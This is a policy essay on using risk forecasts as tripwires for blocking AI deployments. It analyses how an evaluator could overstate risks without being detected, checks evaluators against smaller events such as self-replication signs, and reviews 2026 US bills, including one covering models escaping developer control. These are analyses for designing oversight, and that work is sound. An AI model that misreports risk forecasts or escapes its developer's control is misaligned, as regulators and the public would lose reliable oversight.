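When regulators block an AI system because its forecast risk is too high, no one can observe whether it would have caused a serious incident, so it is hard to tell how well the rule works. Suppose laboratories ask to deploy 100 systems, and regulators block any system with a forecast risk of a serious incident above 5%. One evaluator gives honest forecasts. Another gives the same forecasts up to 5% but multiplies every higher one by ten, capped at 100%. Regulators would block the same systems under either evaluator, so the incident record couldn't show which one was exaggerating.

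| Systems | True risk | Honest forecast | Exaggerated forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1% | 1% | 1% | Deployed and scored |
| 10 | 6% | 6% | 60% | Blocked and never scored |

Both evaluators block the same ten systems and have identical records on the other 90, with an expected average squared error of about 0.010. If regulators had allowed all 100 deployments, the honest evaluator's expected error would have been 0.015 and the other's 0.044.

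The exaggeration matters if officials use the forecasts for more than a yes-or-no decision. Abaluck wants the forecasts to help show when costly action is worthwhile. A regulator might ask for one more safeguard if the forecast probability of harm is 6%, but shut down the whole research programme if it is 60%.

An evaluator could also get safe systems blocked without anyone noticing. If it forecast 10% for 20 of the 90 safer systems, regulators would block 30 systems instead of 10, and its record on the remaining 70 would look just as good. Understating a risk is easier to detect, because the system is deployed and may cause an incident. An agency that chose evaluators by their published records would therefore tend to favour those that overstate risk. Paying for accuracy would not solve this, because no payment rule can guarantee an honest forecast about a deployment that has no chance of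 happening.

Even the scored forecasts would reveal very little about how accurately evaluators predict the worst disasters. If 90 deployed systems each had a one in 1,000 chance of killing a million people, there would be a 91% chance that none did. In that case, an evaluator that had forecast one in 10,000 would score slightly better than one that had forecast the true risk.

#### Testing evaluators on smaller events

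Abaluck proposes testing the evaluators on events that happen more often. He suggests model release dates, the benchmark scores of unreleased models, security incidents short of disaster, signs that a model can copy itself, and tests of how well models persuade people. Evaluators could also forecast how much a new model will speed up the training of older ones. He cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview made the training of a small neural network about 52 times faster, compared with 4 times for a skilled human.

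These tests would catch an evaluator that exaggerated everything. If it raised 100 forecasts from 6% to 60%, only about six of the events would happen. Benchmark scores are particularly useful because a laboratory can measure them on a model that regulators have blocked. Release dates are less useful because the tripwire would delay some releases.

But an evaluator that does well on benchmarks may still be wrong about disasters. Sarma and colleagues warn that good forecasts on short, well-defined questions don't guarantee good ones on long, vague questions. In the biological risk surveys, forecasts were too low for the written virology test but too high for the laboratory trial, so raising all of them to correct the first error would have made the second worse.

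Abaluck would also require evaluators to prove themselves against human forecasters, which may be a low bar for questions about AI. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks more than any other group. Machine learning researchers improved in the second year, but the superforecasters still guessed too low.

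The audit during a pause could provide a partial check on high forecasts. Auditors could open the evaluator's sealed explanation and test whether the blocked model posed the danger it described. If an evaluator had forecast a 60% risk because it thought the model could design a virus, auditors would easily find the error if the model could not. But if it could, they probably couldn't tell whether the risk was 6% or 60%.

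### Forecasts that switch off the tripwire

Forecasters who expect a warning to work have reason to lower their forecasts. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* gives the example of climate change, where predictions of severe harm led to regulation and investment in green technology, which made the worst outcomes less likely. Climate scientists may worry that if their forecasts accounted for this response, people would relax and the response would weaken.

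With a tripwire, as in the earlier example of social distancing, there may be no correct forecast. If the risk of a disaster is 20% when regulators do nothing and 1% when they act, and they act on any forecast above 5%, then a forecast of 20% is too high because it prompts them to act, and a forecast of 1% is too low because it doesn't.

A reader of the essay replied that a stable forecast usually exists. If regulators responded gradually, so that each percentage point in the forecast removed 0.95 points of risk, a forecast of about 10.3% would leave a risk of 10.3%. This argument is correct for smooth responses but doesn't apply to a tripwire, because the response jumps at a single number.

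The essay again proposes giving separate forecasts with and without a response. Abaluck's forecasts assume that development or deployment continues, so they are close to the kind without a response. But the expected response can still lower them.

An evaluator might have to forecast in January the risk from a model due for release in December. Tests in the autumn are equally likely to put the risk at 1% or at 19%, and regulators will block the release if it is above 5%. The model will be released only if its risk is 1%, so the correct January forecast conditional on deployment is 1%. The interventional forecast, which is the expected risk if the model were released whatever the tests showed, is 10%. The conditional forecast doesn't trigger the tripwire in January because everyone expects the December tripwire to block a dangerous release.

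That would be acceptable if the December check were certain and the model could do no harm before release. But part of Abaluck's concern about self-improving AI is that it could do harm before release. And if officials cancelled the December check because of the 1%, the risk would rise to 10%.

The rule for ending a pause could fail in the same way. Suppose work may resume only after the forecast risk given a restart has stayed below 5% for three months. An evaluator might reason that regulators will allow a restart only once the laboratory has fixed the problem, and so forecast a low risk from the first day. The pause would then end after three months even if the laboratory had fixed nothing.

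#### Deployment whatever the forecast says

Better wording can prevent this. The January question could be about the risk if the laboratory releases the model in December with a stated set of safeguards, regardless of the evaluators' forecasts and the test results. The correct answer is then 10%. In the GPT-7 example, the correct answer with the same wording is 1.25%, regardless of why the laboratory usually skips safeguards. During a pause, the question could be about a restart tomorrow with today's safeguards. Each question should also specify whether anyone can stop the system afterwards.

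Rewording the question doesn't make the high forecasts checkable, because regulators would still block those systems. Regulators would have to trust that the evaluators had ignored what a release would reveal, as instructed. FutureSearch's decision forecasts require the same trust. The reworded question is still better for a tripwire, because it is the one regulators need answered and its answers are no harder to check.

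Abaluck concedes that counterfactual forecasts, of what would happen under a different choice, matter more for decisions in principle. He uses conditional forecasts because the effect of regulation depends heavily on its details, and because a high conditional forecast at least shows that some action is needed. The first reason applies to comparing remedies, such as a pause and a new safeguard, but not to the forecast that sets off the tripwire, because that forecast needs only the details of the laboratory's own plan. And a low conditional forecast doesn't prove that action is unnecessary, as the 1% forecast in January shows.

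### Bills that would let the government block models

The United States has no law that uses forecasts in this way, but several proposals from 2026 would let the government stop a model. In July, Representative Ted Lieu proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

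By 4 December there were three major AI bills, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Status on 4 December 2026 | Who evaluates models | Distinctive feature |
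|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer | Government staff inside the companies | Limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December | Independent organisations | Approval required before any release |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

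The SAFE AI Act is the closest to Abaluck's proposal, because it would give evaluators inside access and have them test models before a company used them, even internally. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), also describes emergency powers over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Those powers would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months, by which time companies might have trained and released several generations of models.

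A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress comes closer to using a forecast as the trigger. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Requiring an imminent risk would also rule out most of the early warnings that Abaluck wants, since his forecasts cover up to a year ahead.

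Any of these rules would change what a forecast conditional on deployment means. Under the MONITOR Act, for example, the forecast would describe only models that regulators had approved, so a low forecast of harm would be a poor argument for abolishing the approval process.
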